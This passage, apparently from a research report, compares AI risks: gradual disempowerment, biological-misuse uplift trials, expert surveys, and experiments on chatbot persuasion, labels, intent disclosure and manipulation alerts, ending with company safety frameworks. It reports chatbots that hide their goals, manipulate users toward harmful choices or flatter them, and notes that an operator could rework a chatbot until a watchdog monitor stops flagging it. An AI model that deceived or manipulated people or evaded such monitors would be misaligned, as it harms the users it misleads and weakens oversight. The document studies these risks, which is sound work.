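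People might also see what is happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Speakers who noticed that "delve" sounded like a chatbot could stop saying it, but a company that notices it has handed too many decisions to AI may be unable to take them back without losing customers to its rivals. It would probably need a law that binds those rivals too.

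## Biological misuse: the evidence, and how the three risks compare

Gradual disempowerment would take years, and no single event would mark the point when people lost control. Biological misuse could cause its greatest harm through a single event, because a contagious pathogen spreads without further help from the attacker or from AI. How much AI adds to this danger depends largely on uplift, which is how much more AI helps an attacker than the other tools they would have had.

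### Answering questions and working at a bench

Uplift is large when the task is to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems that they solved on a computer. Those who could use language models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. That is about 3.4 times the accuracy. The paper reports "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. AI made a clear difference on every set of tasks except one, which asked for long written answers about viruses.

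Laboratory work also takes practical skill, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the stages of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions of the models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

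Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Because there were so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, though it does count heavily against the forecast that about a quarter of novices would succeed with AI.

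Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The range includes the possibilities that AI has no effect or slightly lowers the chance of success, though the model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at least a little.

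AI seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them finish. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that step. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn this early progress into success, or might get stuck at the same hard steps as everyone else.

Participants' habits may explain why the gains were modest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a skilled person's hands are doing. The models also made technical errors that a novice would struggle to spot. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine, and heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Better models and more experienced users could remove some of these obstacles, so Hong and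 colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The trial did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. AI might therefore help them more than it helps novices, though they also need less help.

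The tested models are now more than a year old. Most assessments of newer models' biological risk come from the companies that built them, and outsiders can rarely check these assessments in full. A company's interests could bias its judgement in either direction, because it may want a model to seem safe enough to sell or so powerful that only a careful company should build it.

### What 272 experts estimated

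Few measurements exist for the worst outcomes, and expert opinion is a poor substitute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of danger. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

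If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. If they took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts estimated that only five of the 24 risks would stay above 10% and none would fall below 5%, which gives the ranges in the last four rows.

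| Category | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to cause mass harm through persuasion, deception, hacking or weapons design, among other things, whether by misuse or by accident | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI for hacking, autonomous weapons, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 12% |
| False or misleading information | AI that spreads falsehoods inadvertently | 5% to 10% |
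| Disinformation and influence at scale | People using AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship in order to manipulate politics and behaviour | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised falsehoods that leave people without a shared set of facts | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of human agency | People handing key decisions to AI, or losing control over them | 5% to 10% |

None of these figures is an estimate for biological misuse alone. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, attributes the high ranking of weapons and cyberattacks to AI's skill at coding and hacking. The study places persuasion under dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest estimate, so it can't show that experts consider weapons a greater danger than influence.

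The experts could count an event as a "catastrophe" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A wave of hacking that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", which is a much narrower claim than the one the experts assessed.

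The scale may understate the danger from influence. An authoritarian takeover of one country ranks as "severe", one level below catastrophic, and only a global collapse reaches the top level. Harm that builds up after 2030 doesn't count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change.

Each percentage is an average, and the experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes. Suppose that a fifth of them put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the rest put it at 1%. The average would be

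$$0.20 \times 60\% + 0.80 \times 1\% = 12.8\%$$

which is the published figure for false information, although nobody in this example believes it.

Different people also rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 71 in false information, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give higher chances of extreme events than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were considering a catastrophe that kills around 800 million people.

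### How the question changes the order

Other surveys have asked about the same dangers in different words. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London survey from the summer of 2024, which invited nearly 100,000 researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes what leading industry figures tell its reporters in private.

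| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | How much concern does each scenario deserve? | 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of manipulated public opinion |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Which of these negative effects could AI have? (a list to tick) | Disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime were the top three |
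| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? (in their own words) | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3.4%, manipulation 1.9% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Which three of these 24 risks concern you most? | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8%, power centralisation 23.5%, disinformation and influence 22.1% |
| Axios | What AI risk worries you most? (in private) | Almost all said a deadly pathogen |

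False information ranks high among people's worries when they rate or tick items on a list. Most of them have seen a fake video or a wrong answer stated confidently, and they can tick false information without giving up any other item. When they can name only one worry, many choose something more general. When asked about catastrophe, people are more likely to pick dangers that are unlikely but terrible.

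These surveys also had different respondents and dates, so wording can't explain every difference in their results. The two University College London questions are easier to compare because the same people answered both. Disinformation was one of the three most common choices from the list, but fewer than one in ten people named misinformation as their main worry.

The results also depend on how researchers categorise the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues have no category for biological weapons, so they presumably put any answers about them under malicious use or misuse. Their example of misinformation is an answer about fake videos "influencing people e.g. in how to vote", which would fit manipulation just as well. If they had sorted such answers differently, manipulation might have scored much higher than 1.9%.

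The Delphi study divides influence into even more categories. Disinformation and influence at scale was chosen by 22.1% of experts, and loss of consensus reality by 21.6%. Some experts probably chose both, so the share who chose at least one is between 22.1% (complete overlap) and 43.7% (no overlap). By contrast, the study puts hacking and every kind of weapon into a single category, weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% chose. A survey that merged the influence categories and separated hacking from pathogens could easily have reversed the order.

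Researchers have also disagreed over whether these questions should be asked. Half of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objects that the questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers take the possibility seriously.

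The 5% estimates are consistent with the University College London result, in which only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about a harm they consider nearly certain. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control, so part of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become.

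The Axios report is the weakest of these sources as a survey because it doesn't give the number of people asked or most of their names. It also says that a killer pathogen "isn't a likely scenario". But the heads of several AI companies, including Altman, have also raised the fear publicly. In June 2026 they signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived biological weapons and called for more safeguards. When Altman told Carlson that unforeseen effects worried him more, he may have meant that pathogens are the worse danger but unforeseen effects are more neglected. Asking people only what "worries you most" doesn't show whether they mean the worse danger or the more neglected one.

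### Six differences between the risks

The table compares the risks directly on points that matter for deciding what to do. Most of the entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Biological misuse | Misinformation | AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes needed for a catastrophe | Possibly one | Usually many, unless a falsehood reaches a decision-maker in a crisis | Many people moved the same way, or a few powerful ones |
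| Speed | Days to months after a release | Hours to spread, often longer to cause harm | Weeks for a campaign, years for everyday use |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, though early containment can limit them | Many beliefs respond to correction, but acts based on them may be permanent | Most opinion shifts fade, but lost institutions may not return |
| Visibility | Preparation is hidden, and an outbreak may go unnoticed at first | Anyone can check a public claim, but not a private chat | Each user sees only their own conversations |
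| Quality of evidence | One sizeable laboratory trial with novices, and no direct test of the feared event | Good on belief, weaker on spread and social harm | Good on short-term opinion, thin on behaviour over years |
| Cost of restricting the capability | Low for most users, higher for biologists | Moderate, because a filter can also suppress true claims | High, because useful advice also persuades |

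The number of successes needed changes how much a modest uplift matters. If each of $n$ attackers independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose 50 people attempt a biological attack over some period, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' central estimate, that chance rises to 6.8%. If AI instead persuades another 50 people to try, without improving anyone's odds, it rises to 9.5%. Apart from the 1.4 estimate, the inputs are invented, but the example shows that a trial of how well people perform can miss a large part of the risk, because it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack because they believe AI can help them.

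Persuading one voter involves no comparable threshold. A chatbot that changes one person's mind has almost no effect on society, so the average effect in a few thousand volunteers is a sensible guide to the total effect, provided that people outside the experiment have similar exposure. An average is a much worse guide to biological risk, which depends on the most capable and most determined people.

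It is hard to judge whether AI's influence is reversible just from how quickly opinions fade. In the experiments with expert persuaders, most of AI's effect on attitudes faded within months. But if a referendum takes place before the effect fades, the resulting law can remain in force after voters' opinions have changed back. Biological harm is also only partly reversible, because public health workers can contain some outbreaks but can't undo the deaths that have already occurred.

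AI influence can be harder to detect than an outbreak, which eventually shows up as sick people even if nobody knows where it began. A slight bias in a popular chatbot's answers may produce no victim who can report it, since someone who votes differently because of a chatbot will usually think the decision was their own.

The clearest difference may be how much restrictions interfere with legitimate use. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a company can refuse such requests without most of its customers ever noticing. The refusals mainly affect researchers who develop vaccines or study disease. A chatbot that never persuaded anyone, however, couldn't explain why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics. Developers can try to remove deceit or hidden sponsorship, but removing all influence would mean removing such advice too.

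### Whether biology should come first

The case for putting biological misuse first starts from the size of a single failure. Suppose that AI adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. Its average toll is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

even though most centuries with such a risk would pass without that particular attack's happening more than once, if at all... The average would be the same as for a danger that reliably killed 10,000 people every year, but society could recover from the steady loss more easily than from 10 million deaths at once.

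The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 probability, which is invented. We can't get the real figure from Hong and colleagues' trial, or from the Delphi estimates, which combine pathogens with hacking and much else. Without a reliable probability, the same arithmetic could rank almost any imaginable disaster first if its toll were large enough. Pandemics are a better-grounded fear than most, though, because COVID-19 showed that a new disease can kill millions of people.

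Refusing a small set of requests does little harm, which strengthens the case for restriction. If refusals make a terrible outcome even slightly less likely, a company doesn't need an exact probability to justify them. But they work only on models that the company controls. As Axios points out, anyone can adapt an open model in private, outside any regulatory regime. Some of the best protection may therefore lie outside AI, in controls on materials and early detection of outbreaks.

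Ranking biological misuse first also doesn't settle where the next researcher or million pounds should go. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how dangerous each risk was, but not how easy it would be to reduce. If Altman is right that many capable people already work on biological misuse, one more person might achieve more on a neglected risk. That depends on how much useful work remains, since a problem can be far from solved even when many people work on it.

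### Whether influence deserves equal standing

The case for treating AI influence as seriously as the other two risks is that it affects how a society responds to every other risk, including biological misuse. During a pandemic, people decide whether to accept a vaccine, and legislators decide whether to fund laboratories and border checks. If AI sways those decisions, it can make an outbreak worse even if it played no part in starting it. It could also weaken public support for rules on AI, and the companies that run the most popular chatbots have a stake in those rules.

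This role is easy to miss in some lists of AI risks because they sort dangers by final outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five classes of risk, with misuse for destruction separate from misuse for seizing power. He doesn't give influence its own class, but he includes influence operations among the ways a hostile AI might dominate the world.

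A rough calculation shows how strong the effect would have to be. Let $H$ be the expected harm from biological misuse and $T$ the expected harm from all the risks a society faces. If AI influence makes the society's handling of every risk worse by a fraction $f$, it adds harm of $f \times T$. This equals the harm from biological misuse when

$$f = \frac{H}{T}$$

If biological misuse accounts for 25% of all expected harm, AI influence would have to increase the total by 25% to match it. If biological misuse accounts for only 2%, a 2% increase would be enough. This calculation leaves out any harm that influence causes directly, such as people losing control over their own judgement.

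Nobody has measured $f$. Kalla's covert chatbot moved opinion on one policy by about one percentage point in eight weeks, and a shift of that size would rarely change how a government handles an emergency. But public decisions don't always change in proportion to opinion. A one-point shift can reverse a vote that splits 50.4 to 49.6, though not one that splits 60 to 40. Influencing a few officials could also matter more than slightly shifting the opinion of a whole population.

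The fraction could even be negative. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a population that consults an accurate assistant might handle the next pandemic better than it handled the last one. Influence would still deserve attention, because whoever controls the assistant could later change what it tells people. But the reach of influence into every other problem doesn't by itself show that it does harm, since schools and newspapers have the same reach.

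Biological misuse also has some of this reach. A severe pandemic can wreck an economy, lead to emergency powers and reduce trust in government. The argument therefore gives stronger support for taking influence seriously than for ranking it equal to biological misuse.

In practice, "equal standing" could mean equally strict limits or equally serious measurement. The case for equally strict limits is weak, because limits on persuasion would burden users much more than limits on help with pathogens. The case for equally serious measurement is much stronger. Researchers can randomly assign a few thousand volunteers to different versions of a chatbot and compare their opinions a year later, whereas they can't run a trial of a pandemic.

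## Protections for users that have been tested

Researchers have run randomised trials of several ways to protect people from AI influence. The simplest is a label saying that an AI wrote a message or is answering in a chat. Others include telling people what a chatbot is trying to achieve, teaching them how AI can mislead, and flagging manipulation as it happens.

### Labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans saw a message written by GPT-4o. The message supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it.

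The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no reliable difference. People who saw the label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw none, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. Disbelief in the label can't explain this, because nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it. But the word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, and a plainer label might have reduced the messages' effect slightly.

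*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Gallegos and colleagues, who measured whether opinions changed rather than how people rated the arguments. A reader can rate an argument as less persuasive and still be swayed by it.

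### Stating the chatbot's aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a label with a statement of intent in live conversations. They recruited 1,500 British adults and used 60 policy positions from the British experiments of 2025, mostly ones on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 argued for one position over two to six rounds, supposedly on behalf of a campaign. The researchers told it to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

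Two of the three groups saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout it. The plain label reflected a European Union rule, in force since 2 August 2026, that people must know when they are talking to an AI.

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| AI label | A card and banner saying that the messages came from "an AI chatbot, not a person" | 13.1 |
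| AI label and intent | The same card, plus "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, its instructions and the fact that these told it to hide its goal | 6.3 |

The statement of intent cut the shift roughly in half. Any effect of the plain label was probably smaller than 3.7 points in either direction. People learned almost nothing new from the label. Even in the group without one, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

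People who knew the chatbot's aim reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. They were no angrier than the others, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention.

Knowing the aim also changes what someone should conclude from a one-sided answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a pension reform and thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a serious drawback. A neutral adviser would mention such a drawback 80% of the time. If she assumes the chatbot is neutral and it mentions no drawback, the chance that one exists falls to

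$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

A campaign's chatbot wouldn't mention the drawback even if it existed. If she knows she is talking to one, she can't infer anything from its silence, and the chance that the drawback exists stays at 50%. The label "AI" doesn't help her, because a neutral adviser could also be an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the news that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. If so, a notice might work less well when a company states its aim openly. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had persuaded them after the card had warned them about it.

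Disclosure had less effect in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A warning and "Sponsored" labels made no reliable difference to how many people chose a sponsored book, although a reduction of about 12 percentage points is within the margins of error. Those shoppers had little at stake, whereas someone who learns that a chatbot is campaigning about immigration may have an opinion to defend.

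#### Who would disclose an aim

A statement of intent protects people only if the operator makes one and tells the truth. Requiring one suits a company or registered campaign that a regulator can inspect. It would not have protected people from the Reddit accounts that posed as ordinary users, because their operators hid even the fact that an AI was writing.

Participants who saw the statement of intent also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that voluntarily disclosed its intent would therefore lose persuasive power and goodwill, while a rival that kept quiet would lose neither.

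### A short lesson about AI persuasion

A school or newspaper can teach people about AI persuasion without help from a chatbot's operator. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph lesson. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives. It added that people can prompt models "to persuade or manipulate", and that models may emphasise one side of an issue.

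In the first experiment, 1,992 American participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, people who had read the warning changed their views 48% less than people who hadn't (plausible range 37% to 60%).

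The protection was small in absolute terms, with a combined reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average. Half of that would be about 4 points, so the combined figures probably give the two experiments different weights. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, though both estimates are imprecise. The general warning may already contain the most useful information, that a chatbot can have an aim, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's plain label left out.

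Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether someone who reads the paragraph will still be on guard a few days later. And because the paragraph is about language models, it may not help someone who mistakes a covert AI account for a person.

### The cost to useful persuasion

A warning would do harm if it made people reject accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not a reliable change. But people can say they trust AI in general and still dismiss a true correction, and Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on a chatbot that was correcting false beliefs.

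*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did test a different warning in that situation. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk them out of these views. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party.

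Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a loss of

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 28\%$$

The share of people who completely reversed their view also fell, from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants looked for flaws. A general lesson about AI is less provocative than an accusation of party bias, so it might do less damage. Still, the resistance that protects people from a misleading chatbot can also stop a chatbot from correcting their misconceptions.

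Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what people use chatbots for. If conversations with AI would change someone's mind for the better 18 times and for the worse twice, a warning that halved both numbers would prevent nine helpful changes and one harmful one. The warning would be worthwhile only if the harmful change mattered more than the nine helpful ones together.

People seem to be bad at telling which claims to doubt. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Advice to be careful may therefore not help people doubt the right claims.

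Changes to the chatbot can be just as indiscriminate. Limiting the AI to human speed and message length made it less persuasive but also less informative. An instruction to be accurate is more selective, since it weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them. However, only someone who controls the model can give that instruction.

### Warnings during the conversation

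Another way to leave useful advice unaffected is to warn people only when a chatbot manipulates them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and brought up an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who saw no warnings.

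The system took the tags from the plan in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real protective tool would usually have only the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. The 78% therefore shows what warnings might achieve with excellent detection, which the researchers couldn't reproduce without the plan.

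Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026, *AI Watchdog*) built a browser tool in which a separate AI model reads the conversation and alerts the user when it detects tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In an experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation. The alerts reduced the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%.

People who had to type a response to each alert followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not reliably different from the result with simple alerts or with no alerts. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand didn't reliably help either. The experiment had only about 30 people in each of its five groups, so it could easily have missed a real benefit and is weak evidence against Orchinik and Rand's lesson.

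Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, yet those who received the simple alerts still followed fewer of the recommendations. An alert may therefore make people hesitate even if they can't identify what is wrong.

An independent tool like this could help users when an operator refuses to disclose its aims. But a determined operator could test its own chatbot with the tool and rewrite the chatbot's instructions until the alerts stopped.

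### Repetition, children and unintended influence

All of these experiments tested a measure in a single session. People who pay attention to a notice the first time may ignore it by the hundredth. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer-security research in which people grew used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings varied in appearance. Repetition could also help, if people gradually learn to ask who is behind a chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same assistant with and without a notice over months of use.

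The experiments tested adults, but some of the proposed warning-label laws are mainly meant to protect children. A warning that a chatbot is trying to change your opinion helps only someone who knows how to weigh a one-sided argument. A teenager may know this as well as an adult does, but a seven-year-old may not.

Influence that nobody intended is harder still to warn about. The closest test concerns sycophancy, which training can produce by accident. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the participant's side. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a banner that added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also mentioned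 harm to relationships and well-being.

The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But people were still about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the stronger warnings, a reduction in people's certainty of up to 0.2 standard deviations. However, the researchers worry that such labels could give users "a false sense of protection".

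Flattery may be harder to resist than a political argument, even for someone who knows what the chatbot is doing. Flattery supports what the person already believes, so to resist it they have to question their own opinion instead of defending it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also knew which bias to warn about, because they had created it. A company can't warn users about a political slant that it hasn't discovered in its own model. A general lesson might still help, since it doesn't need to name the slant, but Orchinik and Rand tested theirs only on chatbots instructed to persuade.

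## Company safety policies and laws

A company can look for biases in a model before releasing it, and a law can require it to do so. The company can warn users only about the biases it finds. Several AI developers have published safety policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the developer would then take.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), all from the spring of 2026, treat the three risks unevenly. Each document groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

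| | Biological misuse | AI influence | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Two danger levels, for significant and for severe harm | One "exploratory" level, which the company tests on people | No level of its own |
| OpenAI | Three tiers of capability | On the list of risks, but without tiers | No tiers of its own |
| xAI | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests, plus filters on requests | A word game against another AI model | A possible result of manipulation, plus a test of how often the model lies |

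### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version keeps it as a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches this level if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specific high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI counts. The company warns that it may change the definition substantially because research on the subject is young.

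This wording excludes many kinds of influence. It would not cover a chatbot that steered every shopper towards a sponsored novel, because little depends on the choice of a novel. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors", so an unintended political slant falls outside the threshold, although other Google policies may cover it. Google DeepMind considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address misuse by its own staff. The threshold therefore mainly covers persuasion by outsiders, who have the most trouble reaching an audience, and omits accidental slant in assistants that already have one.

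Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested the model against the threshold. In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, similar to those by Akbulut and colleagues, the company compared the effect of flashcards with that of a Gemini model told to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro had a greater effect than the flashcards on most measures but was not reliably more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it used manipulative tactics more often. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold.

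Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the same verdict for the next model. Its largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with the cards, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 30% of the people who read cards changed their minds, that ratio would give

$$3.6 \times \frac{30}{70} \approx 1.54, \qquad \frac{1.54}{1 + 1.54} \approx 61\%$$

of the people who talked to the model. That is a large difference for a model that passed. The framework doesn't state what ratio would count as "substantially" changing beliefs, so an outsider can't work out how much room was left.

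A model's result also depends on the subject of the test. In the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 49% of people in the finance study strengthened their preference after talking to a manipulative Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 17% of those who read cards. The odds ratio is about 4.7, which is only a rough figure because it combines three countries. It suggests that a model could pass a test on one subject and come much closer to failing on another.

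These tests measure how well a model persuades when told to, but not whether it agrees to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 almost always tried to persuade when asked to promote controversial or conspiratorial claims. Newer GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. Google's outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. Both results can be right, because a polite, well-argued case for a conspiracy theory may not look overtly harmful.

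### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly restored it

In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept biological and chemical capabilities but dropped persuasion.

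OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The same revision introduced five criteria for tracking a danger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

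A danger has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI presumably thought that persuasion failed at least one. It may have failed the last, because most shifts in opinion fade within months, although the result of an election lasts longer. Severity is also open to dispute, because nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion has changed the course of a society. Persuasion probably didn't fail the "measurable" criterion, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people.

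Critics responded at once. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers it is still learning to assess. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its rules on how people use its products.

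The substitutes are weaker than a tracked category in some respects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models the company sells do not yet fully follow it. A ban on campaigning also mainly restrains campaigns that identify themselves.

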